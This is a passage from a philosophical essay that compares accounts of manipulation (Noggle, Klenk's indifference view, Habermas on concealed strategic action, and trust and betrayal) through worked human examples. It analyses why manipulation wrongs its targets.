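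These standards apply whether or not the influencer accepts them, but they govern how he forms his view of her, not what she ought to believe or feel. The fault is therefore still in the manipulator. Since the principal does not intend to lead her astray, the fault is closer to the arrogance that Baron finds in manipulative people, who presume to know what others need.

### Objective and mixed standards

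Jason Hanna openly accepts objective standards. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. Her deliberation must actually be worse, and the manipulator's opinion of it doesn't matter. On this view, the principal who uses his tone of voice to stop the student from thinking is guilty of manipulation, whatever he believes about her proper place.

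Werner objects that two people might reflect carefully, agree that a certain attitude is right, and be mistaken. If one then helps the other to adopt it by non-rational means, Hanna's view seems to imply that this is manipulation. For example, a pastor might use music to deepen the faith of a parishioner who wants a deeper faith. On Hanna's view, whether he manipulates her might depend on whether God exists. Hanna's version also explains much less by reference to the manipulator. He must still intend to use the means, but he need not be culpable, and his influence is manipulative because it damages the target's thinking.

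*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a draft of Barnhill's later published account, keeps the manipulator's ideals but adds a condition about the target's interests. In one of her fictional cases, Karl Rove tells George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions, including the invasion of Iraq, will get him re-elected. Rove believes this but also thinks it excessively selfish to invade a country for that reason. Noggle's account implies that Rove manipulates Bush, whereas Barnhill thinks he is only advising him. She contrasts this with a father who makes his daughter feel so guilty about a trip to Brazil that she cancels it. Both men encourage a response they consider inappropriate, but excessive guilt typically works against a person's interests, while excessive self-interest typically does not. Barnhill therefore counts an influence as manipulation only if it makes the target fall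 short in ways that are typically against her interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances. She says "typically" because a nurse can manipulate a stubborn patient into taking medicine he needs.

This amendment cannot help with Egon, because adding a condition to Noggle's account can only reduce the number of people who count as manipulators. The published definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, omits "intentionally" and the statement that the ideals are the manipulator's. Barnhill came to think that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standards count. She may well be right, since many people would call Egon manipulative without hesitation but be unsure about the pastor.

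Noggle later proposed different standards for different purposes. According to Werner, Noggle would judge whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively by that person's own ideals, but use objective ideals for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should be allowed to nudge their patients. Werner objects that nothing connects the two standards. A hospital's practice could then be manipulative as a policy even though no doctor who followed it acted manipulatively.

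### From intentions to mistakes

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation by the mistakes that trickery and pressure both induce. This definition concerns how the influence operates, whereas his 1996 definition concerned what the manipulator attempts. He has also changed his explanation of why manipulation is bad. According to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is bad because mistakes are bad.

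Whether this account counts Egon as a manipulator depends on what counts as a mistake. Werner observes that an earlier version, from 2020, seems to avoid the question, and that Noggle presented it as an extension of his original view, which may mean that the influencer's standards still apply. If they do, the account can still fail to include Egon, because he does not think that a widow makes a mistake when he charms her into leaving him her house. If the standard is objective, the account includes him, but the problem of the pastor returns.

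The new explanation also does not easily explain why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges a worry that it doesn't capture how people experience manipulation as a violation, and Cohen questions whether mistakes have the right sort of badness. Suppose a traveller misses her train because a stranger, who is confused himself, sends her to the wrong platform. He has not manipulated her. If he sends her there on purpose, he has wronged her, though her mistake and its consequences are the same. The badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is bad for the target, but Noggle still seems to need the intention he emphasised in 1996 to explain why the stranger wrongs her only in the second case.

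A liar who tells a subscriber that people who cancel usually regret it clearly intends to lead her astray. A salesperson who says the same thing may have no opinion about whether it is true, so he is not trying to get her to believe something he considers false. Klenk's definition, which is based on indifference, still counts him as a manipulator.

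## Indifference to whether the target sees good reasons

The salesperson in the cancellation case warns of regret only because doing so keeps customers. If an accurate price comparison kept more of them, he would read that out instead. Claudia Mills had this attitude in mind when she wrote about causal levers in a 1995 essay on manipulation in politics. Such a manipulator chooses a reason for what it will get people to do, whether or not it supports doing it.

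### Good arguments as levers

Mills also writes that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin points out that this is in tension with her remark about levers. She notes that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, but the reverse is also true. Someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best, and then has nothing to disguise.

Gorin's main example is Candidate Green, who runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on this, so she asks polling experts which issues voters care about, adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, argues for these positions persuasively, and wins. She then aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were the right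 ones, so that they followed good arguments to correct conclusions. In another example, someone gives you sound advice for two months so that you will later believe an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it.

Neither example isolates indifference to reasons. Green hides how much emissions matter to her, and your adviser hides the lie he is planning, so they might seem manipulative because of this concealment. The politician in Klenk's version, who argues well for protecting the environment without caring about it, is a better test because she has no unpopular programme to hide. But the voters presumably think she means what she says. Suppose she told them she was making these arguments only because they polled well, and invited them to judge the arguments for themselves. She would be just as indifferent, but it is much less clear that she would be manipulating anyone.

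### What the manipulator doesn't care about

Klenk's manipulator, unlike Noggle's, need not intend to lead anyone astray. He chooses a means of influence because it works, whether or not it helps the target see the reasons she has.

For Klenk, a means of influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can reveal reasons, but so can pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion. A photograph of a famine, for example, may be an honest way to ask for money.

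On this view, whether an influencer manipulates depends on whether he cares that his method shows the target good reasons, not on whether he cares about the result. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer need not care what happens to the people who read it. Parents of small children often care a great deal whether the children do what they have reason to do, but use whatever gets them to do it. Klenk thinks that the parents are manipulating and the marketer is not, so a manipulator in his sense can be entirely benevolent.

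Klenk called this attitude "carelessness" in early papers such as *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, and "negligence" in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Since *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* he has called it "indifference". As he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan with great care and are careless only about whether the target sees good reasons.

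### Two conditionals and a later definition

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk states the view by means of two conditionals, which he calls Negligence I and Negligence II. More descriptive names are easier to follow:

- *Choice conditional:* if the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- *Method conditional:* if the influencer had chosen this method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

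Under Klenk's formal definition, someone manipulates if he violates either conditional, but according to the text leading up to it, a manipulator violates both.

On the standard reading of such conditionals, a conditional with a true "if" clause is true just when its main clause is. So once the influencer has chosen a method, the method conditional is true just when the method reveals reasons. If the method doesn't reveal them, the choice conditional is false too, because he chose the method anyway. Anyone who violates the method conditional therefore violates both, so the "either" version amounts to the choice conditional alone. The "both" version counts people as manipulators whenever their methods fail to reveal reasons, whatever they care about, so it is no longer an account of the manipulator's attitude.

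In 2024, Klenk drops the conditionals and defines manipulation as influence directed at some goal, where the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means.

An honest but inept persuader is a useful test of these definitions. Suppose Tom wants his elderly neighbour to understand why she should have a flu jab. He draws her a chart of infection rates, which she cannot follow. She books an appointment because she is touched by the trouble he has taken. The table compares Tom with Mark, who threatens to hurt himself unless Carola eats his cooking, with Klenk's politician, and with a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it.

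| Influencer | Choice conditional | Method conditional | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | False | False | Manipulation |
| Cafeteria manager | False | False | Manipulation |
| Politician | Unclear | True | Manipulation |
| Tom | False | False | Not manipulation |

The conditionals are false of Mark only if "reasons" means the reasons Carola already had. His threat gives her a new reason to eat and makes her aware of it. Klenk remarks that coercers rely on their victims having good reason to comply. So he needs to distinguish revealing a reason from creating one. The 2024 definition needs this distinction too, since Mark wants Carola to notice the reason he has created.

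The cafeteria manager's case is more straightforward. He puts salad at the front of the counter because this changes what pupils take, and they learn nothing about salad from its position. If he put up labels because he wanted pupils to know how much sugar was in each dish, he would be persuading them. He would not be influencing them in the relevant sense if he arranged the dishes alphabetically, with no thought of what anyone would choose. Klenk says only that the original case is "arguably" manipulation, and people who find the manager's conduct innocent may see the case as a counterexample.

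The politician's arguments do reveal reasons, so the method conditional is true of her. Whether the choice conditional is true depends on what else one imagines changing. If voters respond only to good arguments, then she would have dropped arguments that revealed nothing, because they would have won no votes. In that case the choice conditional is also true, and she is not a manipulator. To get Klenk's result that she is one, we have to imagine arguments that reveal nothing but win just as many votes. Klenk adds the method conditional to deal with cases like hers. He imagines someone who can influence the perfectly logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs, and thinks that even this person could manipulate Spock. But the proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the method conditional is true of the sender and gives no grounds for counting the sender as a manipulator.

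Tom is the clearest counterexample to the definition. His chart reveals nothing and he chose it, so both conditionals are false of him, and he counts as a manipulator whether the definition says "either" or "both". This is plainly wrong, since he would have thrown the chart away if he had known his neighbour couldn't follow it.

One can repair the choice conditional by asking what the influencer would have done if he had believed that the method would work without revealing reasons. Tom would have tried something else, while Mark, the manager and the politician would have gone ahead. The method conditional is then unnecessary. If Klenk kept it as an alternative sufficient condition, Tom would again count as a manipulator.

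The 2024 definition gives the right result for Tom more directly, because he chose the chart in order to show his neighbour her reasons, even though it didn't. So does the definition in *(Online) Manipulation*, on which a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons. That paper also applies the idea to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. Klenk asks whether the designers would have chosen the reminders even if these had not revealed reasons to be mindful. If they would have, because they only wanted people to use the app more, the reminders are manipulative. (The paper says that the answer "no" makes them manipulative, apparently by mistake.)

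The indifference account is harder to apply when motives are mixed. A doctor may choose a clear diagram partly to help her patient understand and partly to save time. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), Klenk tentatively suggests that the aim of revealing reasons need not be the influencer's main motive, but that it should lead the influencer to choose the same means in a range of other circumstances. This suggestion seems harsh. It might make the doctor a manipulator even on a quiet day, when she patiently explains the diagram, if she would start frightening patients into treatment as soon as the clinic got busy.

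### The comparison with bullshit

Klenk compares the manipulator to Frankfurt's bullshitter, who disregards the truth. The comparison helps to show how Klenk's view differs from Noggle's. A liar has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't. Klenk's manipulator likewise needs no opinion about what would be ideal for his target. The view can therefore include people whom Noggle's account leaves out. The narcissist Maria flatters people because flattery works, and Egon is not trying to help someone see her reasons when he deceives her.

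However, someone can manipulate without bullshitting. Imagine a fundraiser who checks every figure she uses, but chooses which ones to put in her letters by testing which bring in the most money. She is not bullshitting, because she makes sure that everything she writes is true, but on Klenk's view she is still manipulating her readers.

Frankfurt separates the bullshitter from the liar, but Klenk's definition includes manipulators of both kinds. A man who lies to hide his wife's best reason for leaving him badly wants her not to see it, so he isn't indifferent to whether she does. He counts as a manipulator by Klenk's definition because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain his lie, but "indifference" is an odd name for his attitude.

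Klenk observes that hardly any fraudsters deceive for the sake of deceiving; they deceive to get money. This is true, but a fraudster who needs his victim to believe a false story still intends her to believe it, as a means. It seems better to say that all of Klenk's manipulators lack a certain kind of care, some through indifference and others through hostility. On this view, we have no reason to expect them all to be equally blameworthy.

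### Greetings, flirting and advertising

Many ordinary attempts to influence people have little to do with revealing reasons. A man greets his neighbour in a cheerful voice because he wants to put her in a good mood. A woman on a date laughs more than the joke deserves. A perfume company runs an advertisement showing a beautiful couple on a beach. If all three choose their means simply for their effect, they are all manipulators by Klenk's definition.

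The definition excludes some such cases. Klenk includes only influence that has a goal, so a "good morning" said out of pure habit doesn't count. Gestures can also reveal reasons. The woman's laugh may show her date that she likes him, which he would probably want to know. Klenk's example of purposeful influence, shouting "Hold the door!", seems innocent for a similar reason, since it tells the person at the door that someone is coming. But the definition still covers the perfume advertisement, and someone who laughs at every joke because it makes people like her.

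In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that very many economic exchanges will count as manipulative, because the sellers do not aim to reveal the buyers' reasons. He even allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. He thinks this breadth is harmless as long as people do not assume manipulation is always objectionable. By 2024 he was more cautious, at least about generative AI, and called it "a key challenge" to avoid classifying such systems too broadly.

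Accepting that the account is this broad weakens the argument from unity, which relied on a shared attitude to explain why people object to both trickery and pressure. If a man who cheers up his neighbour has the same attitude and nobody objects, the attitude alone cannot explain the objection.

The marketer with the medicine poster raises a related difficulty. Suppose two companies put up identical posters listing the same true benefits. One does this to inform people, and the other because its tests showed that facts sell more medicine than pictures. Klenk must say that only the second company is manipulating the public, since it has the politician's attitude. Passers-by could not tell the posters apart, and most would probably not mind which one they had read.

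### When a situation calls for persuasion

Klenk argues that manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that require persuasion in a given context. He thinks lovers may sometimes manipulate each other legitimately. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, but they owe children more explanation as the children grow up. A perfume advertisement may violate no norm, since few people expect one to give reasons, but a surgeon who gets a patient's consent by sounding alarmed violates a strict norm.

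This answer separates greetings from blackmail, but the norm has two possible readings. If it requires people to use methods that reveal reasons, the politician does not violate it, because she gave the voters good arguments, and the wrong in other cases lies in the method. If it instead requires people to choose their methods in order to reveal reasons, she does violate it, but it is unclear what complaint the voters have, since they got the arguments they were entitled to.

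One possible complaint is that she did not respect them. Klenk says that manipulators treat people like automata that sometimes happen to run on reasons. This explanation does centre on the manipulator. But lovers and parents who manipulate have the same attitude to their methods, and Klenk does not think that they always do wrong. So he has to appeal to something other than the attitude to explain why it is disrespectful at a political rally but not at home.

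The voters might complain instead that they could not rely on her. She gave them good arguments only because these won votes, and she would have switched to empty slogans if those had polled better. Klenk makes a similar point about autonomy. Someone who chooses methods only for their effect will often, though not necessarily, leave the target with less opportunity to understand her situation. This is a good reason to want politicians who care whether their arguments are sound. But on this explanation, the politician's indifference is objectionable because of the danger it poses to voters, so the explanation partly depends on the target after all.

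Klenk seems to accept this. He imagines omniscient, perfectly rational beings, who would notice all their reasons without anyone's help. He thinks manipulation among them would be much less of a problem because it would make no discernible difference to its targets. He concludes that facts about the targets matter to the moral assessment of manipulation, even though only facts about the manipulator determine whether something is manipulation.

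An exchange between Klenk and Ulrik Franke about algorithms also raises the question of what indifference contributes to the wrongness of manipulation. Klenk had argued that a company can manipulate people by explaining how its algorithm works. For example, a credit-rating company might publish an explanation to satisfy the law and win its users' trust. Klenk regards this explanation as manipulative if the company did not design it to reveal reasons for trusting the system.

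Franke replied in 2024 that avoiding this kind of manipulation means promoting what Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty. Negative liberty is freedom from external constraints, while positive liberty is living as one's "higher self" would choose. Berlin warned that people can abuse this ideal by claiming to know what others' higher selves want. Franke saw a similar risk in requiring companies to improve their users' decision-making.

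In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024), Klenk answers the charge of authoritarianism by saying that he is asking companies to provide good information, not to help users realise their higher selves. This is closer to negative liberty, since people need to know what their options are before those options are really open to them. The ideal of revealing reasons also concerns how people are influenced and does not prescribe what they should end up believing or wanting. These replies largely meet the charge, but companies still have to judge what their users need to know because, as Klenk points out, an accurate explanation is of little use to someone who has no idea what a credit rating is.

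Klenk's last reply is that the indifference view is first of all an account of what manipulation is, and that anyone who wants to restrict manipulative explanations must give a further ethical argument. A company might explain its algorithm for the wrong reasons and still act permissibly, perhaps because it informs its users well. A permissible act can be pro tanto wrong, but Klenk does not argue that this one is. If the company's indifference does not by itself show that it has wronged its users, the politician's indifference does not show that she has wronged her voters either. The voters' best complaint may be that she let them think she was trying to work out with them what was worth doing, when she was only trying to win.

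## Bad faith and concealed strategic action in Habermas

The voters' complaint is that the politician acted in bad faith. Someone acts in bad faith when she takes part in an exchange as if she shared its purpose while secretly pursuing another. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) analysed this kind of conduct in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He wanted to explain how speech enables people to coordinate their lives, and he discussed manipulation mainly as a way speech can go wrong. The relevant chapter also appears in his *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998).

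### Two attitudes and three claims

Habermas divides social action according to the attitude of the people taking part. A person who acts strategically is oriented towards success and tries to influence other people's decisions to achieve his ends. In communicative action, people are oriented towards reaching understanding. They still have their own ends, but they pursue them only if they can agree with each other about their situation and fit their plans together.

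Habermas treats trying to reach an understanding with someone and merely trying to influence him as two different attitudes, not two descriptions of the same act. He thinks competent speakers know intuitively which attitude they are taking. He also thinks nobody can simply cause another person to agree. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has complied, but he will not think he and the robber reached an agreement. To agree, he would have to accept something the robber said as valid.

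A speaker who seeks understanding claims at once that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it given the norms that apply, and that she is sincere. Usually only one claim is explicit, but the hearer can challenge any of them, and the speaker takes on an obligation to defend what she has said. An earlier essay in *Communication and the Evolution of Society* connects the claims with what the hearer gets from the exchange. Truth lets him share the speaker's knowledge, sincerity lets him trust her, and rightness lets the two agree against a background of norms they both recognise.

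### One conversation in four versions

Suppose Ben and his sister Anna have inherited their mother's house. Ben says, "The roof won't last another winter. We should sell." The roof really is in bad condition in all four versions of this conversation.

In the first, a case of communicative action, Ben is worried about the roof and wants to decide with Anna what to do. She can ask how he knows about the roof, remind him that they promised their mother to keep the house, or ask whether he just wants the money. If she shows him that they can afford the repairs, he will drop the idea.

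In the second, Ben adds that he will stop paying his share of the bills unless Anna agrees, or he offers her a larger share of the price. This is open strategic action. Habermas says that someone who simply demands something makes a claim to power and relies on threats or rewards to get it accepted. Anna may resent the threat, but she knows how Ben is trying to get her to agree.

The other two versions are concealed strategic action, which means pursuing success over others while appearing to seek agreement with them. In the third version, Ben has gambling debts and doesn't care about the roof. He mentions it because Anna dreads large bills, and he lets her think they are working out together what to do with the house. Habermas calls this kind of conscious deception "manipulation". Ben need not say anything false about the house, because he deceives Anna about his own aim in the conversation.

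In the fourth version, Ben has no debts and believes he is worried about the roof. In fact he has never forgiven his mother for preferring Anna, and he can't bear to see Anna in the house. When she finds a cheap roofer, he starts to worry about the damp, and when she deals with the damp, he discovers that the neighbours are noisy. Habermas calls this unconscious deception systematically distorted communication. Gross contrasts it with manipulation, in which a person deceives others rather than himself. Habermas links systematically distorted communication to what psychoanalysts call defence mechanisms, which disturb a person's relations with himself and with other people at the same time.

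Manne's Joan, whose extravagant gifts make her relatives feel guilty without her consciously intending it, seems to belong with the fourth Ben. Habermas would not call either of them a manipulator, though many people would. This disagreement may not matter much, because in both the third and fourth versions Anna spends weeks in a discussion that her arguments cannot affect. Only the third Ben intends this, though the fourth might have noticed that his reasons kept changing. Ben's intention makes a large difference to how much he is to blame, but less to what Anna can complain of.

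The classification also helps explain why some deception is innocent. A poker player who bluffs wants his opponent to form a false belief, but he does not pretend that they are trying to reach an understanding, and everyone at the table expects strategic action. Similar deception would be manipulative if he were advising a friend about her savings.

### Is manipulation parasitic on sincerity?

Habermas argues that using language to reach understanding is its "original mode", and that using it to get results out of people is parasitic on this. He relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. When Ben tells Anna about the roof, he performs the illocutionary act of warning her in saying it, and may also perform the perlocutionary act of frightening her by saying it. Ben cannot warn Anna unless she can recognise his remark as a warning. But Habermas, following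 P. F. Strawson, holds that a speaker must keep perlocutionary aims to himself if he wants to achieve them. One of his examples is a host who tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure, and who must not let the guest find out why he is telling it.

One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Someone who engages in concealed strategic action gets his result by getting his hearer to understand and accept what he says.
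2. She accepts it because she takes him to be sincere and able to defend it.
3. She would not take him to be sincere unless people often were.
4. Sincere speakers do not depend on deceivers in the same way.
5. So concealed strategic action is parasitic on sincere communication.

Habermas gives more support to the first step than to the second. He points out that a speaker cannot use words to steer someone who doesn't understand them, but the same is true of a robber, whose victim has to understand the threat. The second step is plausible only because the argument is about concealed action. The third Ben would fail if Anna assumed her brother always had a hidden motive.

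If the argument is sound, it shows that manipulation depends on something manipulators do not supply. It still needs a moral premise to show that manipulation is wrong, since a parody also depends on the work it parodies. One might compare the manipulator to a fare dodger, who can travel free only because other passengers pay, but this seems to imply that Ben wrongs speakers in general, whereas Anna will think he has wronged her.

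The three claims suggest a better premise, which is that Ben implies he is sincere when he talks to Anna as if they were deciding together. She agrees to sell partly for that reason, so he has obtained her agreement on terms he did not keep. Noggle rejected the idea that manipulators break a contract among people in general, but Ben's commitment is to one person and arises from what he says to her. This commitment also explains how he can wrong her with a true remark about a roof.

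However, this explanation appeals to more than Ben's state of mind, because it makes his motive wrongful only in combination with what he led Anna to expect. If he had the same debts and cared as little about the roof, but told her openly that he needed the money, he would not have broken any commitment to her.

### Aims that a speaker can admit

Many perlocutionary aims do not have to be secret. A doctor can tell a smoker that she is going to try to frighten him, then succeed by showing him a scan of a diseased lung. Someone who insults a rival in public usually wants him to know that the humiliation is deliberate. Yet Habermas includes both frightening and humiliating among the acts whose aims a speaker may not declare. He is right that one cannot humiliate a person just by saying "I hereby humiliate you", the way one can promise by saying "I promise". But the fact that declaring such an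 aim does not achieve it doesn't show that declaring it prevents the speaker from achieving it.

Habermas's definition of communicative action is also very demanding, because it requires everyone involved to pursue only illocutionary aims with their words. Suppose a woman wants to see her friend happy, so she tells him that his exam results have arrived early. She has a perlocutionary aim, so she seems to be acting strategically, though she does nothing wrong. Habermas can deal with some such cases. If the first Ben warns Anna and she sells the house because she accepts the warning, she is acting on a commitment she made in accepting it, and he has not manoeuvred her into anything. But the friend's happiness is not a commitment, so this reply does not cover the exam case.

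Plot, in *A Critique of Habermas's Contribution to Democratic Theory*, objects to the sharp division between strategic and communicative action, and to what he calls the moralisation of speech-act theory. He thinks the two are intertwined in political action. A union leader may sincerely argue for a strike while hoping that the employers will hear the cheering and lose their nerve. Habermas allows that speech between people seeking understanding can have strategic effects on third parties, but he cannot as easily allow that the leader also wants to stir up the members she is arguing with.

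Tugendhat (1985), in *Habermas on Communicative Action*, raises the more basic question of what place communicative action has among actions in general. Perhaps reaching agreement is just another goal, so that people who seek it are also oriented towards success. Even if so, the first Ben would still differ from the third, because he wants an agreement that Anna is free to refuse for reasons of her own, while the third wants her signature.

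Later in the same chapter, Habermas concedes that perlocutions also occur within communicative action. At the start of a conversation, people may understand their situation too differently to speak directly, so one of them drops hints. Ben might mention several times that money is tight before he can bring himself to tell Anna about his debts. Such hints are compatible with seeking understanding if everyone involved seeks it in the conversation as a whole. In later essays Habermas distinguishes several kinds of perlocutionary effect, including ones that follow openly from what a speaker says, such as the pleasure someone takes in good news. Only one kind has to remain hidden from the hearer. The revision is an improvement, but it means that we have to identify manipulation by its concealment rather than by the distinction between illocution and perlocution.

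### Hidden intentions

Several analytic philosophers define manipulation in terms of hidden or insincere intentions without using a theory of language. The simplest account is Belohrad's, on which manipulators deceive people about their intentions. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, he compares manipulation with lying. Someone who projects a false intention has manipulated even if his plan fails, just as a liar has lied even if nobody believes him. Belohrad concludes that manipulation is prima facie immoral because it involves deception.

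Gregory Whitfield's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is slightly weaker. It says that a manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he thinks she wants, using methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. A man who sighs to his daughter that he will be all alone at Christmas can say afterwards that he was only describing his plans. She may be fairly sure what he was trying to do, so he has not exactly deceived her, but she cannot hold him accountable for it. This fits the experience of many people who try to confront a manipulator and end up apologising to him.

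Keith Dowding approaches the subject through the conditions for good persuasion in a democracy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, they forbid a speaker to appeal to reasons he does not accept or to emotions he does not share. This would rule out the third Ben if he thinks the state of the roof is no reason to sell. But it also seems to forbid some honest arguments. An atheist might say to a Christian colleague, "I don't believe any of this, but doesn't your faith tell you to forgive him?" He appeals to a reason he does not accept, but he says so. If the ban applied only to speakers who hide their disagreement, it would permit this argument and would then be another rule against insincerity.

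Michael Kligman and Charles Culver also speak of good faith, but in a different sense. In their view, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly intends to convince someone "in a good faith manner" that an action fits her own rational assessment. He intends instead to engineer her assent by putting calculated pressure on her motives. He can do this openly, so he need not be acting in bad faith in the sense of having a secret purpose. He therefore has more in common with Klenk's indifferent manipulator than with Habermas's deceiver.

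### Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure

These differences matter when the manipulator hides nothing. Consider three people:

- A teenager tells her parents that she wants a new phone and will ask for it at every meal until they buy one.
- A father tells his daughter that he wants her to feel guilty about emigrating, and that he will keep describing his empty flat until she does.
- Three friends tell a fourth that they want him to smoke with them and will think him childish if he refuses, which is true.

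Habermas would classify all three as open strategic action, along with threats and bribes. On Belohrad's account none of them is manipulation, because these people have the intentions they project. Whitfield's account gives the same result, because the speakers have given up the chance to deny what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when people can plausibly deny their intentions. Dowding's conditions don't clearly exclude these cases either. The father may sincerely believe that his loneliness is a reason for his daughter to stay and that she ought to feel guilty. Only Kligman and Culver's account includes all three, and it includes the teenager only if she has planned her campaign and is not just persistent.

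Belohrad discusses a similar case of Joel Rudinow's, in which a wife openly admits that she is being seductive to keep her husband at home. Belohrad points out that the wife can be explicit because she is certain her husband cannot resist. This explains why her honesty doesn't spoil her plan, but not why honesty should stop the plan from being manipulative.

A defender of these accounts could deny that open pressure is manipulation. This has some plausibility, since "emotional blackmail" seems a better description than "manipulation" once the father has announced what he is doing. But an account that excludes most pressure no longer addresses the puzzle behind the argument from unity.

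Open manipulators are often insincere about some smaller matter. The teenager says that everyone else in her class has the phone, the father makes his flat sound emptier than it is, and the friends exaggerate how much they will despise a boy who refuses a cigarette. But we can imagine each case without the insincerity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is easy to imagine pure peer pressure in which nobody tries to create a false belief.

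Nagging may involve a less obvious kind of insincerity. Asking for something, unlike demanding it, allows the other person to say no. By her fortieth request, the teenager still phrases it as a question but will not accept "no" as an answer, so she is only pretending to ask. This is probably the best case for finding bad faith in open pressure, and it fits Habermas's view that communication depends on the hearer's freedom to accept or reject what the speaker says. But the pretence does not deceive her parents. They give in because they are tired, and they would be just as tired if she said "I demand a phone" forty times.

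So besides looking for insincerity in each case, one also has to ask whether the target's complaint would survive if the manipulator were completely honest. If the third Ben told Anna about his debts, she might still agree to sell, and most of her complaint would disappear. If the teenager admitted that her questions were demands, her parents' complaint would be unchanged. The father's case is in between, because his daughter would no longer object that he had exaggerated but would still object that he was using her love for him to keep her at home.

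In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also denies that every case involves deception. He says the same of exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and concludes that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. This doesn't follow if every case has at least one of these features, since all manipulation might then be wrong in some respect, though not always the same one. One could then hold that manipulators break either a rule against bad faith or a separate rule against pressure. Klenk thinks a single explanation is better than a list of separate norms, but a list may be correct if Anna and the teenager's parents have different complaints.

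A complaint of bad faith seems more serious the more the target relied on the manipulator to be sincere. If an estate agent had told Anna about the roof to get her to sell, she might have been annoyed but not very surprised. But she expected her brother to be thinking about the house with her.

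## Manipulation as betrayal of trust by advisers, friends and partners

Anna could have hired a surveyor to look at the roof, but she didn't bother because Ben was her brother. Like Ben, many people who manipulate their friends, partners or clients already have the trust that a stranger would first have to win.

### What betrayal adds to disappointment

In an influential 1986 paper, Annette Baier argues that trust is more than reliance because it "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours in Königsberg, who supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but if he had stayed in bed one day, he would have disappointed them without letting them down.

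Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes several proposals. Baier thinks that we trust someone when we rely on his goodwill. Richard Holton thinks that we trust someone when we rely on him and hold him responsible for what he does, so that we are ready to feel betrayed if he fails us. Karen Jones, in her later work, says that we expect him to treat the fact that we are counting on him to do something as a reason to do it. Katherine Hawley holds that we only need to believe that he has a commitment to do it and that he will do it, whatever his motive.

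On all these views, trust involves risk, because someone who trusts another person leaves certain things to his discretion and does not keep checking on him. A manipulator can exploit this. If Ben had simply been mistaken about the roof, Anna would have been disappointed. But he used her trust against her, getting his way because she trusted him and so had stopped checking.

Not every breach of trust is a betrayal, however. In an example from *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a getaway driver lets a gang of bank robbers down if she fails to turn up, but betrays them if she tells the police about the plan. The paper explains the difference in terms of loyalty, which it treats as taking someone's side against others. Some relationships, such as membership of a gang or a monogamous marriage, partly consist in a commitment to be loyal, and only a breach of that commitment is a betrayal.

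By this standard, much manipulation between intimates is not betrayal. A husband who sulks until his wife agrees to see a comedy instead of a play has let her down, but he hasn't changed sides. Ben's case is less clear. The paper's examples of disloyalty mostly involve a third party, such as the police or a lover, whereas Ben abandons Anna only for himself. But a person's own interests can compete with his loyalties as much as a third party can, so it seems reasonable to say Ben betrayed her.

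### What the relationship allows

Klenk says that manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that require persuasion, which leaves open where these norms come from. Greenspan answers that a manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over another person's choices, and that his fair share depends on the relationship. People often give each other some licence to manipulate. For example, students may let a teacher feign uncritical enthusiasm for a subject because they want her to motivate them. A manipulator who has no such licence, or who exceeds it, violates the trust on which the relationship depends.

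The licence always has limits. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens, and his crew then mutinies and takes the ship. The crew uses the power he gave them for a purpose he did not agree to.

Four people use the same tactic on Nadia. Each talks about the good side of something and steers the conversation away from the bad side.

Nadia has lost her job, and a friend tries to lift her mood by talking about the long summer ahead and the manager she will never have to see again. Greenspan gives cheering up a friend as an example of manipulation that falls within a friend's authority, and notes that announcing the aim might defeat it, since a melancholy person may want to dwell on her misfortunes. If Nadia realises later what her friend was doing, she will probably be grateful. But if he wanted her in a good mood so that she would lend him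 some of her severance pay, he was manipulating her for a purpose that a friend's authority does not cover.

Nadia's doctor wants her to agree to an operation. He tells her that 90% of patients survive it, because he knows that fewer people agree when they hear that 10% die. She has asked him to help her decide, and that doesn't entitle him to make the decision for her through his choice of words. On the morning of the operation, when she has already decided but is frightened, he may tell her the same thing to calm her. Their relationship is the same both times, so what he may say depends on what he is helping her do as well as on their relationship.

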